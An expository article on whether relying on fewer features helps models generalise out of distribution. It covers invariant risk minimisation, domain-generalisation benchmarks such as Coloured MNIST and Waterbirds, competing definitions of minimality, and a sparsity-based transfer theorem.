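# Feature minimality and out-of-distribution generalisation: does relying on fewer features help a model transfer to unseen domains?

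## Why models fail in new domains, and how the failure is measured

Feature minimality is the proposal that a machine-learning model should depend on as few features of its input as its task requires. A feature is any property of the input that the model computes and can use in a prediction, such as the outline of an animal or the colour of the ground behind it. Supporters propose minimality as a way to improve out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, which is a model's ability to perform well on data whose distribution differs from that of its training data. Neural networks often fail to do this. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks built from real data, a tumour classifier scored 93.2% on new tissue samples from its training hospitals and 70.3% on samples from another hospital.

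Some researchers favour minimality because a model with fewer features has fewer ways to depend on a cue that was predictive only in training. Others argue that robust transfer needs many diverse features, so that some still work when others fail. The dispute is harder to settle because researchers use "minimal" in several senses.

### Cows on pasture, camels on sand

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert. A network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues present this as a thought experiment, whereas Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution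 Generalization*, describe it as an experiment on a real network. Because these accounts conflict, the example is safer to use as an illustration than as evidence.

Suppose the photographs come from two countries. Each country is a domain, a source of data with its own distribution (some papers say "environment"). The animal's shape is a core feature, because its relation to the label holds in every domain considered. Papers also call such features "invariant" or, under stronger assumptions, "causal". The background is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. In one country 80% of the cows stand on pasture, and in the other 90% do. This variation is a reason to distrust the link between green and cows, but pooling the photographs hides it and leaves green looking like a good predictor.

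Most of the models in this literature have two parts. A backbone turns the photograph into a vector of features, and a head, usually linear, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give a prediction. A model depends on grass only if the backbone computes something about the background and the head gives it weight. Some methods intervene on the backbone and others on the head. For example, *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) trains one backbone for many tasks and fits a separate linear head for each.

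### Ordinary training and invariant training

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Write $\Phi$ for the backbone, $w$ for the head and $R^e$ for the average loss in domain $e$. With training domains of equal size, ERM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training domains. Nothing in this formula separates core features from spurious ones. Any feature that lowers the average loss is worth using.

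Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, keeps the same sum and adds a constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

The constraint requires features for which the same head is optimal in every training domain. If the backbone encodes the background, the best head for the 90% country puts more weight on green than the best head for the 80% country. No single head is then optimal in both, so the constraint excludes that backbone. Without the constraint, the objective is the same as that of ERM.

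The same paper illustrates this with a small regression. A cause $X_1$ with variance $\sigma^2$ produces an outcome $Y$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ produces an effect $X_2$ with noise of variance 1. In a domain where $\sigma^2$ is 10, the best linear rule for predicting $Y$ puts a weight of 0.91 on the effect and 0.09 on the cause. Where $\sigma^2$ is 20, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. A rule that uses only the cause has a weight of 1 in both domains. It is also the only rule that still works in a new domain where something outside the system sets $X_2$ to a million.

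IRM excludes features whose relation to the label changes between domains, but it does not directly limit the number of features. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a predictor with no features is also invariant, though nearly useless, so the loss term is needed to keep the informative ones. The nested optimisation is hard to solve, so their practical version (IRMv1) replaces the constraint with a penalty, weighted by a number $\lambda$, on how far a fixed head is from optimal in each domain. IRMv1 can miss the invariance even on simple problems.

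Coloured MNIST, from the same paper, is a controlled version of the cow example. The images are handwritten digits labelled as 0–4 or 5–9, but the experimenters flip 25% of the labels at random. They then colour each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. A network trained by ERM scored 87.4% in training but 17.1% in the test domain, far below chance, because it had classified mainly by colour. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test domain. A network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test domain, close to the 75% ceiling imposed by the label noise.

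*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the same problem to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour, with labels of +1 and −1. The ERM solution outputs 0.89 when both bits are positive, and −0.31 when the digit bit is positive and the colour bit is negative. The ERM predictor uses the digit, but this is not enough to protect it, because it relies more on the colour, which decides the sign of the output in all four cases.

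### Counting features and measuring information

Methods that restrict features need a quantity to minimise, and three recur.

An L1 penalty adds $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$ to the training loss, where the $w_i$ are the model's weights. It tends to push weak weights to exactly zero, so people use it to select features. For example, the single-weight loss $\tfrac12(w-0.3)^2$ is lowest at $w=0.3$. Adding $0.5|w|$ moves the minimum to 0, while adding the squared penalty $0.25w^2$ moves it only to 0.2.

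Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, measures how evenly a distribution is spread. If four features have equal shares of a head's total weight, the entropy is 2 bits; if one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. Fumero and colleagues penalise the entropy of these shares across tasks, which encourages different tasks to reuse the same features.

Mutual information, $I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$, is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. In Coloured MNIST, with the two labels equally common, a colour that matches the label 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits about it, and the digit class carries 0.19. The colour also carries 0.53 bits in the test domain, where it matches the label only 10% of the time. Mutual information with the label measures how useful a feature is within one domain, and it does not change if the feature's relationship to the label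 reverses in another.

### The benchmarks

Seven tests recur in the evidence on minimality. The details for PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome come from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), whose testbed, DomainBed, tested many methods under identical conditions.

| Benchmark | Task | What shifts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 classes, 9,991 images | Style: art, cartoon, photo, sketch | Accuracy on the style left out of training |
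| VLCS | 5 classes, 10,729 photographs | Source collection: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | Accuracy on the collection left out |
| OfficeHome | 65 classes, 15,588 images | Kind of image: art, clipart, product, real | Accuracy on the kind left out |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or no tumour in a tissue patch | Hospital | Average accuracy at a new hospital |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | How often bird and background match | Worst-group accuracy over four bird-and-background groups |
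| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic comment | Balance of comments that mention each of eight demographic identities | Lowest true positive or true negative rate over the identity groups |
| Coloured MNIST | Digit 0–4 or 5–9, with label noise | Link between colour and label | Accuracy where the link reverses |

For PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, researchers train on three domains, test on the fourth, repeat this for each choice of the fourth and usually report the mean. The mean can hide large differences between domains. In DomainBed, ERM scored 97.8% on PACS photographs and 77.9% on cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in these datasets the domain changes how images look but probably not how an image maps to its label, unlike in Coloured MNIST. A poor score on cartoons may therefore have little to do with a misleading cue. The network may instead lack features that work on drawings,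 in which case removing features would not help.

Camelyon17 has the clearest practical meaning because it tests whether a model can detect tumours in tissue from a hospital it wasn't trained on. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training patches from three hospitals and 85,054 test patches from another, each labelled by whether its centre contains tumour. Earlier work on similar data suggests that the main source of variation is how laboratories stain the tissue. The drop in accuracy from 93.2% to 70.3% compares patches from different hospitals, so some of it could reflect a harder test hospital rather than the shift itself. *WILDS* raises this problem for all such comparisons and, where the data allow, also trains models on a mixture that includes the test domain.

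*WILDS* separates domain generalisation, where the test domains are absent from training, from subpopulation shift, where every test group appears in training but in different proportions. Waterbirds and CivilComments test subpopulation shift. A better score on Waterbirds shows that a model copes with rare combinations it has already seen, which is only indirect evidence about how it would perform in unseen domains.

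Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by combining bird photographs with separate land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network trained to convergence by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test set, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. Worst-group accuracy has the advantage of not depending on this mix. It does depend heavily on how the network is trained. The same ERM network's score fell to 21.3% with a strong penalty on squared weights and to 6.7% with early stopping, so a claim to beat ERM on Waterbirds means little without knowing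 how the ERM network was trained.

On CivilComments, *WILDS* reports that ERM has an average accuracy of 92.2%, but 56.0% on the worst group. A classifier trained on this dataset may associate the mere mention of an identity with toxicity.

### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that methods designed for new domains improved little, if at all, on ERM, which has no protection against spurious features. They compared ERM with eight such methods on seven datasets, training 45,900 networks. When they chose settings on data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. The best method, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, averaged 67.2%. No method improved on ERM's average by more than one point under any of their three ways of choosing settings. Their ERM also beat the best earlier published results on PACS,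 85.7% against 84.5%, and on OfficeHome, 67.5% against 65.5%.

They attribute the result to a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning and strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts). They add that rival methods might gain from the same treatment, so the result does not refute the earlier work. They also regard augmentation as feature removal, because a network that sees the same cow in several tints learns not to depend on tint. The ERM baseline therefore already deliberately removes some features, and a minimality method has to add something beyond that.

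Later comparisons are mixed. A 2021 version of *WILDS* tested CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on the training group with the highest loss. On Camelyon17, CORAL scored 59.5%, IRM 64.2% and Group DRO 68.4%, all below ERM's 70.3%. Scores varied by six to eight points between repeated runs, so small differences on that benchmark are unreliable. On CivilComments all three clearly beat ERM, with Group DRO at 70.0% against ERM's 56.0%. On VLCS, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) lists IRM at 78.5% and CORAL at 78.8%, slightly ahead of ERM at 77.5%. Through 2022, ERM was hard to beat on unseen domains but weak when the groups were known and methods were scored on their worst group.

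### Choosing settings without looking at the test domain

Researchers must choose settings for every method, such as the learning rate, when to stop training, and the weight on a penalty. In ordinary machine learning, they try several values and keep the ones that perform best on held-out data. In domain generalisation, the most informative held-out data would come from the test domain, but those data are assumed to be unavailable.

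In DomainBed's tests on Coloured MNIST, the gap between IRM and ERM depended heavily on which data was used to choose the algorithms' settings. With settings chosen on training-domain data, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. With settings chosen on test-domain data, the same algorithms scored 70.2% and 58.5%, giving IRM a lead of nearly 12 points. These scores are averages over three choices of test domain and are not comparable with the 66.9% above.

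Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this procedure oracle selection and do not accept it as a valid benchmark, even when they limit each algorithm to 20 evaluations on the test domain. Their objection applies fully to feature minimality, where the main setting is how many features to keep. If a researcher picks the L1 weight by its accuracy on the test domain, the result shows that some level of sparsity suited that domain, but not that anyone could have found that level beforehand.

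The legitimate alternatives also have faults. Validation data from the training domains contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) finds that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often do badly on the test domain, and suggests that these shared correlations are the reason. Holding out each training domain in turn assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains about as much as they resemble one another. In DomainBed, this method gave lower average accuracy (63.8% for ERM), mostly because of Coloured MNIST. *WILDS* tunes on a separate validation set with a shift similar to the test shift but distinct from it, such as photographs from camera traps that appear in neither the training nor the test set. This keeps the test domain out of the tuning but requires labelled data from another domain.

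## What "minimal" can mean

Researchers use "minimal" for at least six properties, and some switch between them without saying so. In the list below, "representation" means the feature vector the backbone produces, and "coordinate" means one entry of that vector.

- Sparse sufficiency: a head can solve each task with only a few of the available features.
- Feature sharing: different tasks reuse the same features, and no feature appears in duplicate or in pieces.
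- Information minimality: the representation keeps as little information about the input as predicting the label allows.
- Sparse activation: only a few features are non-zero on any one input, though they may be different features each time.
- Weight sparsity: most of the weights in the network, including those in the backbone, are exactly zero.
- Minimal invariance: a set of variables is just large enough for the label to depend on it in the same way in every domain.

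*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) defines sparse sufficiency by writing the head as a matrix, with one row per class and one column per feature, and counting the columns that contain any non-zero weight. A task is sparse if the true head has fewer such columns than there are features. If a backbone has 100 features and the head tells cows from camels by outline alone, the count is one. The definition places no limit on the other 99 features, which stay in the representation, where a head fitted later could use them.

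Information minimality limits how much information a representation keeps about the input. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) calls a representation $z$ of an input $x$ sufficient for a label $y$ if $I(z;y)=I(x;y)$, meaning that $z$ keeps all the information $x$ contains about $y$. The minimal sufficient representations are those with the smallest $I(x;z)$. A minimal representation may still have many coordinates.

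Achille and Soatto connect minimality to robustness through nuisances, which they define as variables that affect the input but are independent of the label. When the input determines the label, a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when it is minimal. The pasture behind a cow predicts the label in the training data, so it is not a nuisance in this sense. The result therefore doesn't directly cover spurious features, which are the ones that matter for transfer.

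### Three bits

A small example shows how far the properties differ. Suppose every input consists of three independent fair bits: a shape $s$, a background $b$ and some noise $u$. The label is $s$. The example shows only what each definition counts. It can't show which representation would transfer best, because the background is unrelated to the label.

| Representation | Coordinates | Bits about the input | Coordinates an exact head needs | Non-zero coordinates, on average |
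|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(s, b, u)$ | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| $(s)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(s, s)$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(s \text{ XOR } b,\ b)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $4s+2b+u$ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Eight indicators, one per possible input | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

An exact head is any function of the coordinates, linear or not, that always recovers $s$. The last column is an average over the eight possible inputs.

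The representation $(s,b,u)$ is a copy of the input. A head can predict the label from the first coordinate alone, so the representation satisfies sparse sufficiency as well as any could. It also holds two bits more than are needed to predict the label. Achille and Soatto prove that this surplus, $I(z;x)-I(x;y)$, is an upper limit on the information that a sufficient representation can hold about any nuisance. Here the background and noise together reach that limit. A model can therefore have a very sparse head even when its backbone has discarded no information about the input.

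The representation $(s)$ has the lowest value in every column.

Repeating the shape, as in $(s,s)$, adds no information, and an exact head still needs only one coordinate. But if two tasks both depend on shape, one head can use the first copy and the other the second. Each head is then as sparse as possible, yet the tasks share no features. An L1 penalty does not prevent this, because it is the same whether a head puts a weight of 1 on one copy or 0.5 on each.

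Fumero and colleagues observed this kind of duplication in an experiment on DSprites, a set of synthetic images whose underlying factors (shape, size, position and so on) are known. They trained a network with six features on 18 tasks, each depending on two of the same three factors. They measured the result with a score called DCI, which is near 100 when each learned feature matches a single true factor. Without any penalty, the network scored 27.8. An L1 penalty, which encourages sparse heads, raised the score to 71.9 but left some features split or duplicated. Adding a second penalty that encourages tasks to share features raised it to 98.8.

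In $(s \text{ XOR } b,\ b)$, the first coordinate is 1 when shape and background differ. Neither coordinate alone carries information about the label, since $s$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given either one. Together they determine $s$, because applying XOR to them cancels the background. An exact head therefore needs both coordinates and cannot be linear. This representation holds less information than $(s,b,u)$, but its head needs two coordinates, while a head on $(s,b,u)$ needs only $s$. The two measures therefore rank the representations in opposite orders.

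The single number $4s+2b+u$ runs from 0 to 7 and encodes the whole input. A head can recover the shape by checking whether the number is at least 4. This representation has one feature, as $(s)$ does, but it also contains all of the background and noise. Features in a neural network are real numbers, so a single feature can combine several properties of the input in this way.

The eight indicators are the opposite case. Each is 1 on its own input and 0 on the others, so exactly one is active on any input. It would be hard to make activation sparser without losing information, but an exact head needs four of the indicators, either all those for $s=1$ or all those for $s=0$. Sparse activation can therefore make a head less sparse. The count of active coordinates also depends on an arbitrary choice of encoding. If the bits were written as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, every coordinate in the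 first four rows would be active on every input.

Weight sparsity has no column because it depends on how the network computes its features. Suppose a single pixel encodes the background, and the shape is the XOR of two other pixels, $p$ and $q$. Copying the background takes one weight. The network can compute the shape as $\max(0,p+q)-2\max(0,p+q-1)$, which takes six weights and an offset. A tight limit on the number of weights would then favour the background. Real shapes and backgrounds may not differ in this way in the number of weights they need, but limiting that number does not inherently favour core features.

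### The count depends on the coordinates

The pairs $(s,b)$ and $(s \text{ XOR } b,\ b)$ contain the same information, since either can be computed from the other. An exact head needs one coordinate of the first pair but both coordinates of the second. Achille and Soatto point out that sufficiency and information minimality do not change under any one-to-one re-coding of the representation. The number of features a head needs can change, because it depends on the basis, meaning the coordinates in which the features are written.

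The same thing happens with linear re-codings, which matter more for the linear heads in this literature. On the features $(s,b)$, the head with weights $(1,0)$ outputs $s$. If the features are re-coded as $(s+b,\ b)$, the head with weights $(1,-1)$ outputs $(s+b)-b=s$, so it makes the same predictions but uses two features instead of one.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove the general version. If an invertible matrix $L$ re-codes the features, the best head changes from $W$ to $WL^{-1}$. A head trained without a penalty makes the same predictions either way. However, $WL^{-1}$ can have more non-zero columns than $W$, so a limit on the number of features can exclude the correct head. In the example, a head restricted to one feature is always right on $(s,b)$ but only 75% accurate on $(s+b,\ b)$, because the best single feature there is the sum, and a sum of 1 doesn't determine the shape.

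They tested the consequence in a simulation with two versions of the same features. In the disentangled version, each coordinate corresponded to one true factor. In the entangled version, an invertible matrix mixed the coordinates. Linear regression with an L1 penalty on the disentangled features predicted best when the task used only 5% of the factors and there were very few training examples. With more examples, all combinations of features and regression method performed about equally well. Their analysis assumes a single data distribution, so it describes a benefit for learning from little data, and any benefit in new domains needs a separate argument.

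Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) meet the same difficulty in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, where they try to justify sparsity in general. They call a rule $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ input features. In their example, a network is trained on photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network may have learned to tell cats from dogs, or it may have learned a rule that does this when the pixel is red but gives the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. If "cat or dog" counts as one feature, the sensible rule uses one feature and the strange rule uses two, so a preference for sparsity selects the sensible rule.

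That preference reverses if the features are "animal XOR pixel" and "pixel", because the strange rule then uses one feature and the sensible rule uses two. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that such a description is possible, and add that the first layer of a modern network often applies an arbitrary linear transformation, which can spread a dependence on one coordinate over many. They therefore also study subspace juntas, functions that depend only on a low-dimensional subspace of the input, which need not align with the coordinate axes. This handles linear re-codings such as $s+b$, but not XOR.

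Counting features can still be useful, but only if there is reason to trust the coordinates being counted, such as evidence that they line up with factors that vary separately in the world. Without such a reason, two networks that carry the same information and make the same predictions can have different counts.

### Sets of variables that behave alike in every domain

Minimal invariance is the only one of the six properties defined in terms of more than one domain. It comes from research on finding causes, which usually starts with measured variables instead of features a network has learned.

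*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction. For every subset of the variables, the method tests whether the distribution of the outcome given that subset is the same in all domains. A subset that passes is called invariant. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more under interventions on other genes than in observational data, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only that gene passed.

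The output is the intersection of all the invariant sets, which may differ from the smallest invariant set. Peters and colleagues assume that the interventions do not act on the outcome itself. The full set of the outcome's direct causes is then invariant, so any variable in every invariant set must be one of those causes. If the tests have an error rate of at most $\alpha$, the output contains only direct causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

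To provide this guarantee, the method may leave out some causes. With only one domain, the outcome's distribution cannot vary across domains, so the empty set is invariant and the output is empty. Adding domains can enlarge but never shrink the set of causes that the method can identify in principle. A short output may therefore mean that the domains were too alike rather than that the outcome has few causes.

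*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) uses "minimal" in its ordinary sense. A set is minimally invariant if it is invariant and none of its proper subsets is. There can be several such sets, of different sizes. In one of the paper's examples, $\{X_1,X_2\}$ and $\{X_3\}$ are both minimally invariant. Their intersection is empty, so invariant causal prediction returns the empty set, which is not itself invariant in this example. The paper proposes taking the union of the minimally invariant sets, which here contains all three variables. Under the paper's assumptions, the union is invariant and contains only direct or indirect causes of the outcome, but it can be larger than any of the minimally invariant sets.

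The three bits behave the same way once there are two domains. If the shape bit is 1 in 50% of cases in one domain and 70% in the other, with the label still equal to $s$ and the other bits unchanged, the frequency of the label differs between domains. Every set without $s$, including the empty set, therefore fails. Every set with $s$ passes, so $\{s\}$ is both the intersection of the passing sets and the only minimally invariant set.

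If the variables are two copies of $s$, each copy passes alone and the intersection of the passing sets is empty. Exact copies violate an assumption of the theorems in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, but the example with $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ has the same outcome without copies. If the variables are $s \text{ XOR } b$ and $b$, only the pair passes. Minimal invariance therefore also depends on the coordinates, even though it uses information about domains that the other five properties do not use.

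### How the meanings get mixed

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) adds another sense, in which a single coordinate is minimal for a factor if that factor fully determines it. Each coordinate of $(s,b,u)$ is minimal for its own factor, although the representation as a whole holds two surplus bits. Both copies of $s$ in $(s,s)$ are also minimal for shape, but $s \text{ XOR } b$ is not.

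The meaning of "minimal" sometimes changes partway through an argument. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) begins with four features, one core and three misleading in different ways. It shows that if a linear head may use only one feature and must also satisfy the IRM constraint, the best choice is the core feature. For deep networks, it replaces the one-feature limit with a penalty on the information that the representation holds about the input, on the grounds that removing a feature from a set can never increase this information.

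Less information does not imply fewer features. The representation $(s,s)$ has two features and one bit, while $4s+2b+u$ has one feature and three bits. An information penalty favours the first, while a limit on the number of features favours the second. The penalty may still help in practice, but the four-feature example is weak support for it because the example relies on a limit that the final method does not impose.

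Fumero and colleagues use "minimality" to mean feature sharing, although two of the paper's eight authors, Achille and Soatto, had earlier used the word for information. The formal condition is also looser than its name suggests. They explain it in the main text as ruling out duplicate features, but conclude in the appendix that two tasks can use separate copies of the same factor without violating either sparse sufficiency or minimality. Their proof excludes the duplicates with a further argument about the total number of features the tasks use.

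The paper also uses "minimality" in another sense. On PACS, they fitted the same kind of sparse head to their own backbone and to one trained by ERM. Theirs was more accurate on the unseen style and used fewer features, which they describe as "further demonstrating our feature minimality". They count a feature as used if the average size of its weights in the head exceeds 0.01. This measures sparse sufficiency. If ten tasks use two features each, the count per task is two whether they share both features (two in total) or share none (20 in total). Sharing lowers the count per task only if it also merges features that were previously split into parts.

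The comparison also depends on how each model spreads information over coordinates. Their training favours backbone features that work with sparse heads, while ERM does not, so it may spread the same information over more coordinates. A lower count could mean that their model ignores more of the image, or that it uses much the same information in a basis better suited to sparse heads, and the count alone can't distinguish the two.

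## The argument that fewer features transfer better

The argument for minimality has three premises:

1. The world reaches a learner as distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels, and not as an undifferentiated mass.
2. The rule that determines the label depends on only a few of these features.
3. If a learner relies on only a few features, only changes in those few can hurt it.

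Aaronson and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem in a paper released in March 2026 and since revised. They correct the last premise, because a change in a feature that the true rule uses can hurt even a learner that ignores it. They count input features, so their limit applies to the whole path from input to prediction. Sparse sufficiency is looser because it limits only the head.

### Goodman's emeralds

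The paper begins with a puzzle about induction that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. In the paper's version, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two statements imply different colours for emeralds in 2031.

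An obvious objection is that "grue" is needlessly complicated, because its definition mentions a date and "green" seems to need none. Goodman answers with a companion word, "bleen", which means blue until 2030 and green thereafter. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need a seemingly arbitrary date to define "green", which they would call "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter".

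The cat and dog photographs in the previous section have the same structure, with the top-left pixel in place of the date. No training photograph has a yellow pixel there, just as nobody has seen an emerald in 2031.

Aaronson and colleagues model the grue puzzle with two input features, the time $t$ and a bit $e$ that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The learner predicts whether the stone is green (1) or blue (0). The ordinary rule always outputs $e$, while the grue rule outputs $e$ before a date $T$ and $1-e$ from then on. Both rules fit every observation from before $T$, but limiting the learner to one feature excludes the grue rule, which needs both.

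This settles the puzzle only for someone who already accepts $t$ and $e$ as the features, because a different choice of features reverses the count, as it did with the cats and dogs. Aaronson and colleagues do not derive the features but assume that they come from experience. That seems reasonable for time and for the kind of stone, but it is harder to accept for photographs. A camera records pixels, no rule that uses a handful of pixels can tell cats from dogs, and "cat or dog" becomes a single feature only after a network has computed it.

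### The theorem

Let $D$ be the training distribution and $D'$ the test distribution, both over inputs with $n$ features. A true rule $f$, which depends on at most $k$ of the features, determines the label in both. The learner picks a rule $h$ that also depends on at most $k$ features and labels every training example correctly.

For a fixed choice of $k$ features, the theorem measures how flexible the rules are by their VC dimension $d$, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For linear threshold rules on $k$ features, $d=k+1$.

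Let $A$ be the set of features that $h$ uses together with those that $f$ uses, and let $D_A$ be the joint distribution of those features under $D$. Theorem 3 of the paper states that there is a constant $C$ such that, with

$$m\ \ge\ C\,\frac{d+k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

training examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every $k$-sparse rule $h$ that fits the training examples satisfies

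$$\Pr_{x\sim D'}[h(x)=f(x)]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon$$

on every test distribution for which $D'_A=D_A$. Outside $A$, the test distribution can differ from the training distribution in any way at all.

The term $k\log n$ arises because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter. With linear rules on 10 out of 711 features, $d$ is 11 and $k\log n$ is about 66 (using natural logarithms). Another 711 irrelevant features would increase $k\log n$ by only about 7, because the learner can still use only 10 features.

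These figures show how the requirement scales, but they are a poor guide to how many examples anyone needs in practice. With the explicit constants that Aaronson and colleagues derive, the VC dimension of the 10-sparse linear rules is at most $4d+10k\ln n$, or about 701. That bound is only slightly below 712, the VC dimension of linear rules on all 711 features.

### The proof

One half of the proof concerns only the training distribution. There are at most $n^k$ ways to list $k$ of the $n$ features, and the rules for each list have a VC dimension of at most $d$. The paper shows that a union of $M$ such classes has a VC dimension of at most $4d+10\ln M$. Setting $M=n^k$ gives the $4d+10k\ln n$ above. Blumer and colleagues showed in 1989 that if the number of examples is proportional to the VC dimension divided by $\varepsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor, then with high probability every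 rule that fits them is right on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the training distribution.

The other half carries this accuracy over to the test distribution. Neither $h$ nor $f$ uses anything outside $A$, so whether they agree on an input $x$ depends only on $x_A$, the part of $x$ that lies in $A$. Therefore

$$\Pr_{x\sim D'}[h=f]\;=\;\Pr_{x_A\sim D'_A}[h=f]\;=\;\Pr_{x_A\sim D_A}[h=f]\;=\;\Pr_{x\sim D}[h=f]\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon.$$

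The outer two equalities hold because the rules depend only on $A$, and the middle one holds because the two distributions match on $A$. The inequality is the result for the training distribution.

This chain of equalities would hold for any $h$, including one that used all $n$ features. Sparsity contributes to transfer only by limiting $A$ to at most $2k$ features. Two distributions that match on a set of features also match on every subset of it, so dropping a feature from a rule that still fits the data without it can widen the range of test distributions that the guarantee covers, but never narrow it. When two rules use different features, the number of features doesn't determine which rule transfers better. For example, if only backgrounds change, a rule that uses twenty details of an animal's outline is safer than one that uses the background as its only feature.

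The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. A rule that weights a hundred features equally loses the guarantee if the distribution of any one of them changes, even though its predictions may hardly change. This is one reason someone can accept the theorem and still prefer many features.

### Why both rules' features have to match

The red pixel example shows why the condition has to cover features that the true rule ignores. Here $x_1$ is the animal and $x_2$ is the pixel, with $f=x_1$, $h=x_1\text{ XOR }x_2$ and $x_2=0$ throughout training. If $x_2$ is 1 throughout testing, $h$ is always wrong, even though the distribution of $x_1$ has not changed.

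If we swap the rules, so that the true label is $x_1\text{ XOR }x_2$ and the learner has settled on $x_1$, the learner is again perfect in training and always wrong in testing, even though the only feature it uses has not changed. The informal argument does not cover this case. Relying on few features gives no protection against changes in a feature that the label depends on but the learner has left out.

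The joint distribution of the features must also match between training and testing. Suppose that in training half the animals are cows, all on pasture, and half are camels, all on sand. In testing, half are still cows and half the photographs still show pasture, but animal and background are now independent. Each feature's own distribution is unchanged, yet the accuracy of a rule based on background drops from 100% to 50%. The theorem does not cover this case because the joint distribution has changed. It also gives no reason to prefer shape over background beforehand, since each rule uses one feature. In other cases, the true rule needs more features than a false rule that also fits the training data, so a preference for sparsity selects the false one.

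Some networks may favour the simpler rule without any explicit limit. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied networks that learn functions of bits while part of the input space is missing from training. Their theory and experiments suggest that several kinds of network, including some Transformers, extend to the missing part with the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data. If the bits are written as $-1$ and $1$, XOR corresponds to the product $x_1x_2$, which has degree 2, while $x_1$ has degree 1. With $x_2$ constant in training, such a network would choose $x_1$, which is also the rule with fewer features. But a lower degree does not always mean fewer features, since $x_1+x_2+x_3$ has degree 1 and uses three features, while $x_1x_2$ has degree 2 and uses two. The finding therefore supports a built-in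 preference for sparse rules only where the lower-degree rule also uses fewer features.

Aaronson and colleagues contrast their condition with earlier bounds from the study of domain adaptation, which Ben-David and colleagues began. Those bounds depend on how well any rule in the learner's class can tell the training distribution from the test distribution. If one irrelevant pixel is red in training and yellow in testing, a rule that checks the pixel separates the two perfectly, and the bound becomes useless even though nobody would expect a sensible classifier to fail. The pixel doesn't affect the new condition as long as neither $h$ nor $f$ uses it. The new condition also needs only one training domain, whereas IRM needs several. But nobody can check it in practice, because that requires knowing which features the true rule uses.

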